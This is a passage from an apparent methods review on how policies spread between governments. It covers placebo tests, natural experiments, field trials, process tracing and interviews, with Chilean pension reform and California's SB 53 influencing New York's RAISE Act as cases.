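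Shalizi and Thomas simulated a case of this kind. They gave 400 people a hidden trait, let each name one friend, and made people more likely to name someone near the middle of the trait's range. Only the hidden trait and chance affected the outcome. Yet the difference between the two coefficients was positive, as it would be with real influence, in about 77 per cent of 5,000 runs. A fair test would have given a positive difference in about half of them.

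The same argument could be misleading when applied to states. California's laws may predict New York's later laws better than New York's predict California's. But if states tend to watch large, wealthy states with big technology industries, the watched states differ from the watchers in ways that also affect their laws, and those differences, rather than influence, could produce the asymmetry.

Ogburn also describes a separate problem, which is that related observations carry less information than independent ones. If every pair of *n* states has the same correlation *r*, an average across them is only as precise as an average across this many independent states:

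*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Because of Galton's problem, 50 states with a correlation of just 0.1 between them are equivalent to only about eight independent observations (50 / 5.9). A standard error that treats the states as independent will therefore be far too small, even in a study that has measured every confounding trait.

### A placebo test

Influence takes time, and Egami (2018), in *Identification of Causal Diffusion Effects Under Structural Stationarity*, uses this to check for hidden causes. The test looks for an effect where influence could not have produced one. Egami applied it to physical attacks on refugees in Germany, which earlier research suggested were spreading from county to county. The procedure has four steps:

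1. Set up the ordinary model, in which attacks in neighbouring counties this month predict an attack in a given county next month, after controls.
2. Replace next month's outcome with this month's. The neighbours' attacks this month came too late to affect it.
3. Adjust the controls by adding their earlier values and the neighbours' earlier attacks, and by removing anything that this month's outcome could itself have affected.
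4. Test whether the neighbours' attacks still predict the outcome. If they do, the model has left out something that makes neighbouring counties alike.

A clean result for this month is evidence about next month only if the same causes operate in both. Egami calls this assumption structural stationarity. If unemployment affects attacks in one month, it must affect them in every month, although the size and direction of the effect may change.

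The data covered 402 counties in each month of 2015 and 2016. In a typical month, 6.4 per cent of counties had at least one attack. Egami compared a county where 27 per cent of neighbours, weighted by distance, had seen an attack the month before with a county where none had. With controls for recent attacks, the estimated effect was about 5 percentage points. It fell to about 2 points when Egami also controlled for differences between states and many local conditions. All these versions failed the placebo test. A version that also allowed for a national time trend passed, and its estimated effect was below 1 point and not statistically significant.

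Egami found a larger effect, about 6 points, in eastern counties where more than 9 per cent of pupils left school without a diploma. These counties differ from others in many ways besides education, so the comparison doesn't show that schooling explains the larger effect.

When a model fails the test, researchers can subtract the placebo estimate from the main one. If the main estimate were 5 points and the placebo estimate 4, the corrected effect would be 1 point. This requires the stronger assumption that the hidden cause has the same effect, and is as unevenly spread, in both periods. In the German data, the corrected estimates were similar whichever controls Egami used.

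The test can go wrong if a new cause appears partway through the data, as the federal executive order of December 2025 did for state AI laws. Researchers can analyse the periods before and after the change separately, but there are too few frontier AI laws to divide. The test will also raise a false alarm if places react to each other within a single period. Yearly data would therefore be a poor choice for AI bills, since a legislator can read another state's draft on the day it appears.

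A model can also pass a placebo test because it has the wrong statistical form or too little data. In the eastern counties with many dropouts, one set of controls gave a placebo estimate of about 4 points that was not statistically significant. Anyone who checked only significance would have accepted that model, though its bias may have been large. For AI policy, the monthly number of bills introduced would be a better outcome to test than the three frontier laws.

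### Shocks to one government's policy

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes one government's policy for reasons unrelated to its peers. Researchers often use close elections. A candidate who favours a policy and wins by a few hundred votes could easily have lost by chance, so researchers can compare the neighbours of places where such candidates barely won with the neighbours of places where they barely lost.

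Suppose a narrow win makes the candidate's own state 40 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy, and a neighbour 4 points more likely. If the win affects neighbours only through the policy, each adoption raises a neighbour's chance of adopting by 4 / 40, or 10 percentage points.

The hardest condition to meet is that the policy is the only route of influence. A new governor changes many policies at once, campaigns for them elsewhere and may encourage the party in other states. DellaVigna and Kim's study of parties taking full control of a state avoided this problem by looking only at what happened within that state. A version that looked at other states would measure the effect of the party's victory, and attributing that effect to one law would require further evidence.

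### Election dates in Japan

Shigeoka and Watanabe (2023), in *Policy Diffusion through Elections*, a discussion paper from the labour economics institute IZA, used the timing of elections instead of their results. In April 1947 nearly all Japanese municipalities elected their mayors on the same day, for four-year terms. Over the following decades, mergers and the resignations and deaths of mayors moved many municipalities onto different cycles. By 2007 only about a fifth of those in the study still voted on the common date, and the election dates of neighbouring towns were almost uncorrelated.

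The policy was a subsidy that paid families' share of children's medical costs up to a certain age. Shigeoka and Watanabe collected monthly data on 247 municipalities from April 2005 to March 2015, during which towns raised the age limit 606 times and never lowered it. Towns raised it faster in the year before and the year after an election. In 2018, for instance, both candidates for mayor of Tsushima promised to cover children to the end of junior high school, and the winner did so a year later.

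A neighbour's election date therefore helps predict the neighbour's policy, but there is no obvious reason for it to affect a town's own policy directly. In an ordinary regression, towns with a lower age limit than a neighbour raised theirs by an extra 0.077 years per month. Shigeoka and Watanabe also used election dates as an instrument, relying on the part of the policy gap that these dates and some other variables predict. This reduced the estimate to 0.054, or about eight months of age per calendar year. The 30 per cent drop is consistent with shared local conditions having inflated the ordinary estimate.

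Towns caught up with their neighbours only around their own elections. In the middle two years of a mayor's term, the estimated effect was 0.003 and not statistically significant. It was 0.097 larger in the year before an election and 0.110 larger in the year after one. Mayors in their first term showed no clear pattern. Shigeoka and Watanabe conclude that competition for votes is the most likely mechanism, though they can't rule out learning.

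This is much better evidence of influence than a correlation between neighbours, but the instruments also included the towns' earlier age limits, which were not set by historical accident. The estimates were only slightly smaller when the researchers added towns in the same prefecture that didn't border each other. Influence may reach that far, or the estimates may still reflect some shared pressure.

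The method would be hard to apply to American AI laws. Shigeoka and Watanabe point out that American states hold their elections at the same time, so researchers have little variation in election dates to use. Voters would also find frontier AI laws much harder to compare than towns' age limits.

### Trials that measure interest

Random assignment deals with hidden traits directly, because it doesn't depend on them. Researchers can't randomly assign laws to states, but they can randomise what officials hear about other places.

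Butler, Volden and colleagues did this in surveys of American local officials (*Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, 2015). Officials read short descriptions of zoning and home foreclosure policies in other cities and said whether they wanted to learn more. Those ideologically inclined against a policy were less willing to learn about it. They were more willing when the description emphasised the policy's success or said that members of their own party had adopted it. Even officials ideologically inclined to support a policy were less interested in learning from the other party.

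Saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to act, and people may use surveys to show support for their party. Pereira (2021), in *How do Public Officials Learn About Policy?*, therefore measured what officials did with a real email. In February 2018 the advocacy group Welcoming America wrote to 18,741 elected officials in 4,505 communities about a programme that certifies local governments as welcoming to immigrants. The email included an endorsement from Salt Lake County. Because both parties there supported the programme, Pereira could randomise whether officials saw an endorsement from Republicans, Democrats or both without deceiving anyone.

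Among officials who opened the email, 38.3 per cent clicked on a link. An endorsement from the other party reduced clicking by 4.1 percentage points, or about a tenth, compared with one from the official's own party. Butler and Pereira's survey experiments, in *TRENDS*, found a similar drop, with officials 11.5 per cent less willing to adopt a conservative policy when the other party endorsed it.

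In the email trial, an endorsement from both parties did no better than one from the other party alone. If officials used party labels only to guess a policy's ideology, the joint endorsement should have done better, because it suggests a moderate compromise. Pereira suggests that favouritism towards one's own party fits the result better. Democrats account for most of the effect, so the evidence about Republicans is weaker.

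This shows that the identity of an earlier adopter can change how much attention a policy gets, but it doesn't show how many governments then adopt the policy. The effect on adoption could be tiny. If one in twenty officials who clicked went on to get the policy adopted, a difference of 4.1 percentage points in clicking would become 0.2 points in adoption.

### A trial that measures adoption

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and followed mayors long enough to see what their governments did.

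One experiment tested whether research changes officials' beliefs. In it, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers offered each official the results of a randomly chosen study. Officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see the results, and those who saw them moved their estimates towards the findings. They gave more weight to larger studies, but gave studies from developing countries no more weight than studies from the United States. About a quarter didn't change their estimates.

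The other experiment took place at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap policy that had worked in several trials. Of those invited, 37.9 per cent came. Surveyors telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited, and reached someone in 81 per cent of them.

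Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32 per cent used reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10.3 percentage points. Because mayors chose whether to attend, Hjort and colleagues compared everyone they invited with everyone they didn't, rather than attendees with non-attendees, and scaled up the difference to allow for attendance. The effect of an invitation alone would be about 4 points (10.3 × 0.379).

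The 10.3-point effect has a standard error of 5.3, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 21. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but other results support its direction. Tax officials, who had less reason than mayors to please the researchers, gave answers that implied the same effect. Use of another tax policy, which the session did not promote, did not change.

The trial is good evidence that information from elsewhere can change what a government does, but it doesn't show which part of the session mattered. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that mayors may have responded just to hearing that the policy existed, and that a recommendation without the research might have worked as well. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, so a similar session on frontier AI laws might have a much smaller effect.

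### Designs for AI rules

Researchers could run a similar trial by briefing legislative staff on frontier AI laws. Parinandi and colleagues, Denford and colleagues, and Pham and colleagues all studied what legislators did on AI bills without running an experiment, so the Brazilian trial is the closer model. A trial on AI laws would need a partner that both parties trust, such as the National Conference of State Legislatures, and enough staff to compare.

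Adoption would be a poor outcome to measure. Suppose 25 states receive a briefing, 25 don't, and 30 per cent of states would pass a law anyway. The standard error of the difference would be

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 25 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 25) = 0.13

The briefing would have to raise adoption by about 25 percentage points to reach statistical significance. Assigning briefings to individual offices would give a larger sample, although staff in the same building talk to each other. Researchers could then measure whether legislators asked for bill text, sponsored a bill or used wording from the briefing.

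Researchers could vary the briefing to answer a question that the Brazilian trial left open. One version might describe the duties in SB 53 and name California as their source, while another describes the same duties without naming any state. A difference in responses would show how much California's example mattered apart from the information. Butler's and Pereira's results suggest that naming California could help with Democrats and hurt with Republicans.

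Narrow votes and vetoes, such as those of SB 1047 and Virginia's algorithmic discrimination bill, could serve as natural experiments. But governors don't veto at random, and the lobbying that persuades one governor may also reach legislators in other states. The outcomes of narrow votes are closer to random, though legislative leaders often count votes in advance and hold back bills that would lose.

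Such a study would need dozens of vetoes or close votes on similar bills, plus an independent measure of which states watch each other. Frontier AI laws are too rare for this, but deepfake bills might be common enough. The research on AI bills covered so far compares texts, dates and state characteristics instead. Even a successful study would show only the effect of enacting a bill, because legislators elsewhere can also read bills that failed. SB 1047, for example, may have influenced people because its veto led California to commission an expert report.

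Before a summit, researchers could register their predictions by publishing a dated list of companies, a definition of a safety framework, and a forecast of how many of those companies would publish one with and without the summit. Economists already register trials, and Hjort and colleagues note that the American Economic Association's registry had received more than 2,500 since 2013. METR's and CSIS's comparisons of AI frameworks, by contrast, describe documents that companies had already published.

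The forecast would have to run well past the summit, because a company may hold back a finished framework for the occasion, producing a burst of publications without adding to the total. Registration would stop researchers from choosing, after the event, whichever outcome or deadline made the summit look most important. It would also make a later comparison of signatories with other companies more credible, though it wouldn't create a comparison group itself.

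## Interviews, documents and process tracing

Three frontier AI laws are too few for a hazard model or an experiment, but a researcher can still study each one closely, asking who wrote the first draft, what documents they had, and what changed afterwards. Political scientists call this process tracing. They set out rival explanations of one decision and test them against detailed evidence of how people reached it. Collier complained in *Understanding Process Tracing* that scholars often invoke the method without applying it rigorously.

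### From rival explanations to evidence

Suppose a state's new AI law closely resembles an earlier law in another state. The drafter may have copied the earlier law, the same person may have drafted both, or the two drafters may have worked independently. Each explanation leads a researcher to expect different things:

| | Copying | Common drafter | Independent drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Staff contact the earlier law's sponsors, or at least obtain its text | The same lobbyist or adviser meets sponsors in both states | No relevant contact with the other state |
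| Drafts | The first draft is closest to the earlier law, and later ones drift away | Both first drafts resemble a third document | The aims match, but the wording differs from the start |
| Timing | Drafting starts after the earlier text is available | Drafting may start in both states at once | Drafting may start before the earlier text exists |
| Stated reasons | Memos discuss the earlier law | Memos in both states use the same arguments and examples | Memos discuss local events |

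It helps to write these expectations down before reading the files, since a determined reader can make almost any document fit a favourite explanation afterwards. The last row is usually the weakest evidence because officials choose their stated reasons for an audience. A sponsor, for example, may mention another state's law only to make the bill sound less risky.

### Four tests

Some evidence is much more useful than the rest. Methodologists sort evidence by how much its absence would weaken an explanation and how much its presence would weaken rival explanations. This gives four standard tests, shown here for the claim that a drafter copied an earlier law.

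| Test | Example | If the evidence turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The sponsor once praised the earlier law in a speech | Copying is slightly more likely | Copying is slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The drafter had access to the earlier text before writing the matching passage | Copying remains possible, and so do its rivals | Copying is ruled out |
| Smoking gun | The drafter emailed the earlier law to a colleague with a request to adapt it | Copying is very likely | Copying is only a little less likely |
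| Doubly decisive | A complete version history of the bill begins with the earlier law's text | Copying is confirmed and its rivals are ruled out | Copying is ruled out |

BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, warns that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available. Mahoney notes that a hoop or smoking gun test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test when there is real doubt about it.

In the hoop test above, a missing publication date doesn't prove that a drafter had no access to the text, since legislators had Workday's template before the press published it. The email in the smoking gun test could also concern only a single definition.

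### The tests in numbers

Bayes' rule turns these categories into degrees. It multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent:

*P*(*H*<sub>i</sub> | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*<sub>i</sub>) *P*(*H*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ *P*(*E* | *H*<sub>k</sub>) *P*(*H*<sub>k</sub>)

Here is an invented case. Two laws share a distinctive phrase, and copying, a common drafter and independent drafting start out equally likely.

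| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of the shared phrase | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 52% |
| Common drafter | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 47% |
| Independent drafting | 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 1% |

The shared phrase makes independent drafting very unlikely. It barely helps to show whether one person wrote both laws or one drafter copied another, because the phrase is almost as likely to survive in the first case as in the second.

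A drafting record could help distinguish copying from a common drafter or independent drafting. For example, a researcher might find an email in which legislative staff discuss adapting the earlier law. Most staff who copy would never write such an email, or wouldn't keep it, so we might put the chance of finding one at 30 per cent under copying, 2 per cent under a common drafter and 1 per cent under independent drafting. Finding the email would then raise the probability of copying from 52 to 94 per cent, while searching the file without finding one would lower it only to 44 per cent. This is called a smoking gun test because finding the evidence strongly supports the hypothesis, even though its absence does little to weaken it.

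An interview could have the opposite effect. Suppose a lobbyist claims to have given both states the same text. If the chance of hearing this claim is 50 per cent when it is true and 10 per cent when it is false, the probability of a common drafter rises from 47 to 81 per cent. But lobbyists benefit from seeming influential, so the chance of hearing the claim when it is false may be higher. If it is 40 per cent, the probability of a common drafter rises only to 52 per cent.

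The arithmetic can also double-count evidence. If two officials who describe the same meeting have since discussed it with each other, the second account adds much less than the first.

### Whether anyone can justify the numbers

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, argue for using probabilities even when no data set contains them, such as the chance that a legislative aide keeps an incriminating email. They treat a probability as a rational degree of belief, meaning how confident someone should be given what they know, so they can assign one even to an event that can happen only once. In an appendix, they reworked Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax their economic elites, replacing the four tests with explicit Bayesian analysis.

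Critics have questioned how researchers can put this into practice and whether the benefits justify the effort. The invented case partly supports their doubts. If the chance of the phrase under independent drafting were 0.2 instead of 0.02, the final probability of independent drafting would be 11 per cent instead of 1. If independent drafting had instead started at 90 per cent, with the other two explanations at 5 per cent each, it would end at 17 per cent. Either change alone leaves it unlikely, but a sceptical reader might well want to make both, which would bring it to 68 per cent.

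A researcher can estimate how often independent drafters use a phrase by searching for it in unrelated bills. There is no similar way to estimate how often lobbyists exaggerate, so a careful study would report how much its conclusion depends on its guess about this.

A separate objection is that real explanations often overlap. A lobbyist might hand a drafter the earlier state's law, so that the new law is both copied and the work of a shared adviser. Collier's *2019 Addendum* to the article on process tracing credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations can exclude one another, coexist, or even include one another. In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Fairfield, Charman and Andrew Bennett reply to the critics and defend the method on this point among others. In the invented case, a researcher could add "the lobbyist passed on the earlier law" as a fourth explanation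 and narrow the other three so that none of the four overlap.

The main benefit of assigning probabilities may be that it makes researchers consider other explanations, which they neglect if they stop at finding a matching phrase. A researcher who estimates a 0.9 chance of seeing the match if one place copied the other must also estimate the chance of seeing it if both rules had a common drafter. In this case the two numbers are almost the same, so the match does little to show which explanation is right.

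### Whom to interview and what to ask

An elite interview is a research interview with someone who took part in a decision or watched it closely. Researchers who want to find out where a bill came from don't interview a random sample of legislators, because it could easily miss the one staff member who wrote the text. They start with people named in the documents, such as sponsors, committee lawyers and witnesses, and ask each one who else was involved. Sponsors tend to recommend their allies, so it is wise to start some of these chains of referrals with opponents and people who have since left their jobs.

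In *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo recommend choosing both interviewees and questions to suit the theory that the interviews will test. In *Interviews in Process Tracing evaluations*, Camacho Garland and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three phases. The researcher uses a few early interviews to help build a plausible account, tests and revises it in the main round, and resolves remaining questions in a final round.

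Interviewers can learn more by asking when an official first saw California's text, who sent it, what other texts the official considered and why those were rejected. Asking "Did California influence you?" invites officials to say yes out of politeness or no out of pride. The answers about rejected texts can be the most revealing, because an official who weighed several options can usually describe the rejected ones, whereas one who imitated the first example may never have looked at another.

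Interviewees also have reputations to protect. *Qualitative methods for the study of policy diffusion* (Starke, 2013) observes that policymakers sometimes hide foreign influences to keep full credit for a reform. People who export a policy have the opposite incentive, so a story that importer and exporter both tell is more believable than either account alone. Admissions against the speaker's interest, such as Connecticut senator James Maroney's acknowledgement that Workday had sent him its model bill, also deserve extra weight.

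Interviews also depend on memory, and people tend to remember a decision as more deliberate than it was, especially if it turned out well. An interviewer can bring a dated draft and ask about a specific change in it, or compare the official's account with calendars and emails. Interviews held while the rule is being debated are better still, though participants are more guarded then.

Getting interviews is often the first obstacle. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by state AI committees, used no interviews because state officials are hard to recruit, and it acknowledges that the policymakers' personal views remain unknown. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) began with group workshops but switched to individual interviews to reach busy officials and company staff. In *Regulating Reality* (2025), a study of rules on AI-generated media, people were more open because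 the interviewer worked in the AI field. But an insider may fail to question assumptions that the field shares.

Promises of confidentiality make people more candid but their evidence harder to judge. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), which draws on interviews with European experts in AI regulation, leaves out their occupations so that they could speak freely. That is sensible in a study of how experts understand legal ideas, but in a study of one bill, readers need to know whether the speaker was present when decisions were made. Fairfield (2015) praises the opposite approach in Elisabeth Wood's research on South Africa, which quotes three business leaders at length on how strikes and protests convinced them that only democracy would end the economic disruption. The quotations let readers check Wood's interpretation.

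### Chile's pensions in five countries

In 1981 Chile introduced a system of private pension accounts. Nine other Latin American countries later put similar systems into operation. Their governments may have studied the evidence and made a reasoned choice, imitated a striking example, or given in to the World Bank, which was promoting the same reform. Any of these could have produced the same wave of adoptions.

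For *Bounded Rationality in Latin-American Pension Reform*, Weyland interviewed ministers, officials and members of reform teams in Bolivia, Brazil, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Peru to try to distinguish fully rational learning from bounded rationality. If governments had learned in a fully rational way, their experts should have looked at several models, weighed costs against benefits and redesigned what they borrowed. Weyland instead expected what psychologists call bounded rationality, in which people seize on the most vivid example (availability), read too much into early success (representativeness) and stay close to their starting point (anchoring).

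#### What the reformers looked at

Helga Salinas, budget director of Bolivia's finance ministry, was looking for a way to stop pensions from draining the budget when she heard José Piñera, the architect of Chile's pension privatisation, at a business conference. Privatisation then seemed to her to be the answer. El Salvador had a development loan for modest repairs to its public pension system, but a Chilean consultant hired for that job presented privatisation instead. In Peru, a member of Congress invited Piñera to meet President Alberto Fujimori, and Piñera persuaded him that drastic reform was needed.

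Weyland also asked about the models these countries did not use. Reform team members in all three reported little systematic contact with the experts designing pension reforms in Argentina and Colombia at the same time. As democracies, those two countries could have offered lessons on getting a reform through a legislature, whereas a dictatorship had imposed Chile's. Bolivia had even employed the future leader of the Argentine team as a consultant a few years earlier.

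The Bolivian and Salvadoran teams also overlooked a new European design in which each worker's account exists only on paper and current workers' contributions pay current pensions. It would have avoided the large cost of moving to private accounts. The text of a pension law can't reveal an option that its authors never considered, and this is where interviews add most. (Peru's failure to consider the European design proves nothing, because Peru privatised before Sweden enacted it.)

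#### How they judged it

The returns on Chile's private funds, which averaged 13.81 per cent a year from 1981 to 1994, impressed many reformers. From 1994 to 2003 the average was only 6.37 per cent. Weyland treats the early enthusiasm as a mistake of reasoning, but this evidence needs care because researchers have hindsight, and nobody in Peru in 1992 could have known what returns would be ten years later.

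The fees that Chilean funds charged are better evidence, since officials could have found out about them. From 1981 to 2000, fees cut the annual return from 11.1 per cent to between 7.3 and 7.7 per cent. Reformers also credited private pensions with Chile's rapid growth, but later statistical studies of the effect on savings were inconclusive. According to people involved in the Peruvian reform, the promise of growth finally won over Fujimori, who had doubts about bringing market principles into social policy.

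#### What they copied

A Peruvian reformer named Du Bois told Weyland that "we took 90 percent" of the pension system directly from Chile, and 11 other interviewees gave similar accounts. The three countries did make some changes to the Chilean system. Bolivia admitted only two pension companies for the first five years because its market was so small and fees were a concern. Peru let workers stay in the public system.

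Weyland regards most such changes as peripheral. That is debatable for Peru, where the surviving public system seemed to threaten the viability of the private one.

Costa Rica and Brazil also studied Chile but then considered other countries' models. Costa Rica commissioned a plan from Chile's pension regulator, rejected it out of hand and turned to the main architect of Uruguay's more moderate system. Brazil examined several foreign models and refused to privatise. Weyland attributes the difference partly to their stronger corps of pension specialists, who had other sources of information. Politics could also explain much of the difference, since Costa Rica's parties were committed to a generous welfare state and Brazil's fragmented Congress made any drastic reform hard to pass. Weyland discusses both factors, but five countries are too few to measure how much each contributed.

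#### The World Bank as a rival explanation

Weyland (2006), in *External Pressures and International Norms in Latin American Pension Reform*, tested the claim that international lenders had driven the wave of pension reforms. The timing counts against this claim, because intense contacts with Chilean experts between 1989 and 1991 set off the projects in Bolivia, El Salvador and Peru, and the World Bank became heavily involved in pensions only from 1992. The Bank later supported these efforts, partly by paying for Chilean consultants.

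The Bank pushed privatisation hardest on reluctant governments, such as Costa Rica's and Brazil's, and largely left the enthusiastic ones alone. Governments under more pressure therefore tended to privatise less, and a simple correlation would have made it look as if the Bank had discouraged privatisation.

The timing doesn't rule out all influence by the lenders. In 1990 the Bank and the International Monetary Fund helped push Fujimori towards free-market policies in general by making urgently needed aid conditional on them. Peru's pension reform was part of the programme that followed, so the lenders may have made it possible without proposing it.

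#### What would have happened without Chile

Du Bois, who said Peru had taken 90 per cent of its system from Chile, also said that Peru would have privatised its pensions anyway as part of wider market reforms. One other interviewee said the same of their own country. Weyland replies that the link to market reform was loose. Peru privatised pensions within two years of its drastic economic adjustment, but Bolivia took more than eleven years and Costa Rica about eighteen.

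That answer is good for Bolivia and Costa Rica but weak for Peru, where the short gap fits what Du Bois said. Chile clearly shaped the content of Peru's law. It is still unclear whether Peru would have passed a law of this kind without Chile, even though the researcher could ask the people who wrote it.

#### Imitation or sensible economy of effort

*Rational learning and bounded learning in the diffusion of policy innovations* questions the contrast that Weyland's argument depends on. It applies a model of rational learning to developing countries' decisions to open their economies to trade. Countries responded especially to their neighbours and to outstanding successes, patterns that researchers usually take as signs of bounded rationality. Researchers may therefore be unable to distinguish the two theories from data on who adopted what and when.

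Interviews do better because they show which options people examined, but they can't fully settle whether ignoring the others was a mistake. Weyland reports that officials in Bolivia, El Salvador and Peru changed jobs often and had to launch projects quickly. Under those conditions, a sensible person might also study one good model and stop. The interviews are therefore strong evidence that these teams imitated Chile, but much weaker evidence that they reasoned badly.

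### Where process tracing falls short

Starke's review covers four books on diffusion, including Weyland's *Bounded Rationality and Policy Diffusion*, which extends the analysis to health reform. Starke concludes that process tracing is good at showing that diffusion took place but less reliable at identifying the mechanism. Even showing that diffusion took place can be difficult. The meeting between Salinas and Piñera is about as clear as such evidence gets, and Starke notes that Weyland seldom found anything comparable for the other countries.

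Australia's borrowing of British public sector reforms shows how hard it can be to identify the mechanism by which a policy spreads. Australian officials may have looked to Britain because of colonial ties, trade, economic competition or something else, and learning more about the British programme won't settle which. Starke is more hopeful than the critics who raised this example, because learning should leave traces such as a change in an official's beliefs over time. But officials don't always know why an example appealed to them, so asking them may not help.

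Researchers can also become so interested in the mechanism that they never show that diffusion happened. Michael Horowitz's study of aircraft carriers explains well why Britain had the money and organisation to use them in war and the Soviet Union did not. It gives much less detail on how knowledge of carrier warfare passed between countries. Starke thinks it reads more like a study of parallel adoption than of diffusion.

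Researchers who study one government at a time can miss a common source. Andrew Karch found that Massachusetts, Oregon and Virginia, three very different states, introduced similar bills in five policy areas almost simultaneously. He compared the dates with the timing of national debates and concluded that attention in Washington, D.C. had prompted the bills in all three states. A researcher who interviewed people only in Oregon might have heard an accurate account of local sponsors and missed what the states had in common. Starke therefore recommends combining process tracing with comparisons across cases and explicit reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Weyland's comparison with Costa Rica and Brazil shows the value of including governments that rejected the model or changed it heavily.

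In research on programmes that help migrants return home voluntarily, Sybille Münch objects to searching for a single mechanism. According to a summary in Policy & Politics (2026), Münch argues that policies spread through sequences of actions and interpretations, and that people change what a policy means as they take it up. This view suits cases in which officials learn first and compete later, but it also makes an explanation harder to refute unless the researcher specifies in advance which sequence to expect.

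### Interviews with AI policymakers

Since 2024, researchers have interviewed well over a hundred people who make or influence AI policy, but mostly about questions other than whether rules spread. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) comes closest to following a single decision. It tracked North Carolina's AI plan before, during and after its release, using two rounds of 30- to 45-minute interviews and 49 governance documents, 31 of them from North Carolina. The documents recorded what officials had decided but rarely the limits they had worked under, which came out in the interviews. Carvão and colleagues, whose similarity scores for AI policies appear earlier, also interviewed experts about their scoring tool. They found these experts through personal networks and referrals.

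| Study | People interviewed | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* | 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia | How to report dangerous AI capabilities |
| *Regulating Reality* | 10 policymakers, six North American and four European, and 13 stakeholders of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation | How to govern AI-generated media |
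| *Two Means to an End Goal* | 14 experts from European universities and public institutions | How to explain and contest decisions made with AI |
| Carvão and colleagues | 24 experts, six of them current or recent government staff | A tool for comparing AI policies |
| *Between Niti and Nyaya* | Practitioners in North Carolina, in two rounds | How officials decide with limited time and information |

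None of these studies set out to find which foreign laws or company policies officials had read, adopted or rejected, so they can't show even roughly how many policymakers borrowed from abroad or from a company. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* has the most interviewees, but its interviews are about what governments should do in future. Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to find out how partisanship takes hold.

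Journalists have asked more directly about what legislators use as models. Gross reported in *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers* that some American legislators see the AI Act as an inspiration and others as a warning. News From The States reported in 2025 that many state legislatures were looking to California and Colorado. These reports give general impressions and don't connect any particular clause to a source. The Record's interview with Maroney is more useful because it links a named legislator, a company's template and a specific bill.

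Researchers following Weyland's approach would ask the drafters of each frontier AI law which texts they read, including California's vetoed SB 1047, the EU Code and the companies' own frameworks. They would also ask who supplied each text, in what order the texts arrived and what the drafters left out. They should ask the same questions of sponsors in states where similar bills failed. New York is a good place to start because its March 2026 amendments give interviewers specific changes to ask about. Legislative staff change jobs and old emails disappear, so the interviews will become less informative each year they are delayed.

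## California's frontier AI law in New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These "frontier developers" must publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses.

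Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that use much of its wording. For New York, researchers can compare dated texts from before and after SB 53 and check them against press reports of the negotiations.

### New York voted first

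The New York Legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. Assembly amendments added the duty to publish safety frameworks to SB 53 on 5 September, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. New York's legislators therefore can't have taken that duty from SB 53 when they voted, so the claim that SB 53 led them to act fails a hoop test.

Their stated reasons concerned AI itself. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* cited scams and surveillance abroad that used American models, and OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create biological threats. This fits an independent response to a shared problem, but it doesn't rule out borrowing, because politicians promoting a bill seldom say where they got it.

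The wording suggests that California had influenced New York through a different bill. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text that passed in June. It required a "safety and security protocol" to prevent "critical harm" and applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the previous September, used both terms and the same dollar figure. The two bills also had nearly the same rule on reporting incidents, which gave developers 72 hours to report after learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Both prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

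Independent drafters would be unlikely to produce all of these matches. An event history model would miss this influence because it counts only enacted laws, and California had not enacted SB 1047.

### The governor's rewrite

A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can negotiate "chapter amendments". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the governor signs the original bill, and legislative leaders introduce a second one with the agreed changes.

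In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced the entire text of the RAISE Act with wording taken almost verbatim from California's SB 53. Reporters saw the draft, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, had wanted New York's law to go further than California's. For a time, a veto looked likely.

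The two sides then agreed to use the Californian text as a base and restore some of the legislature's provisions. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

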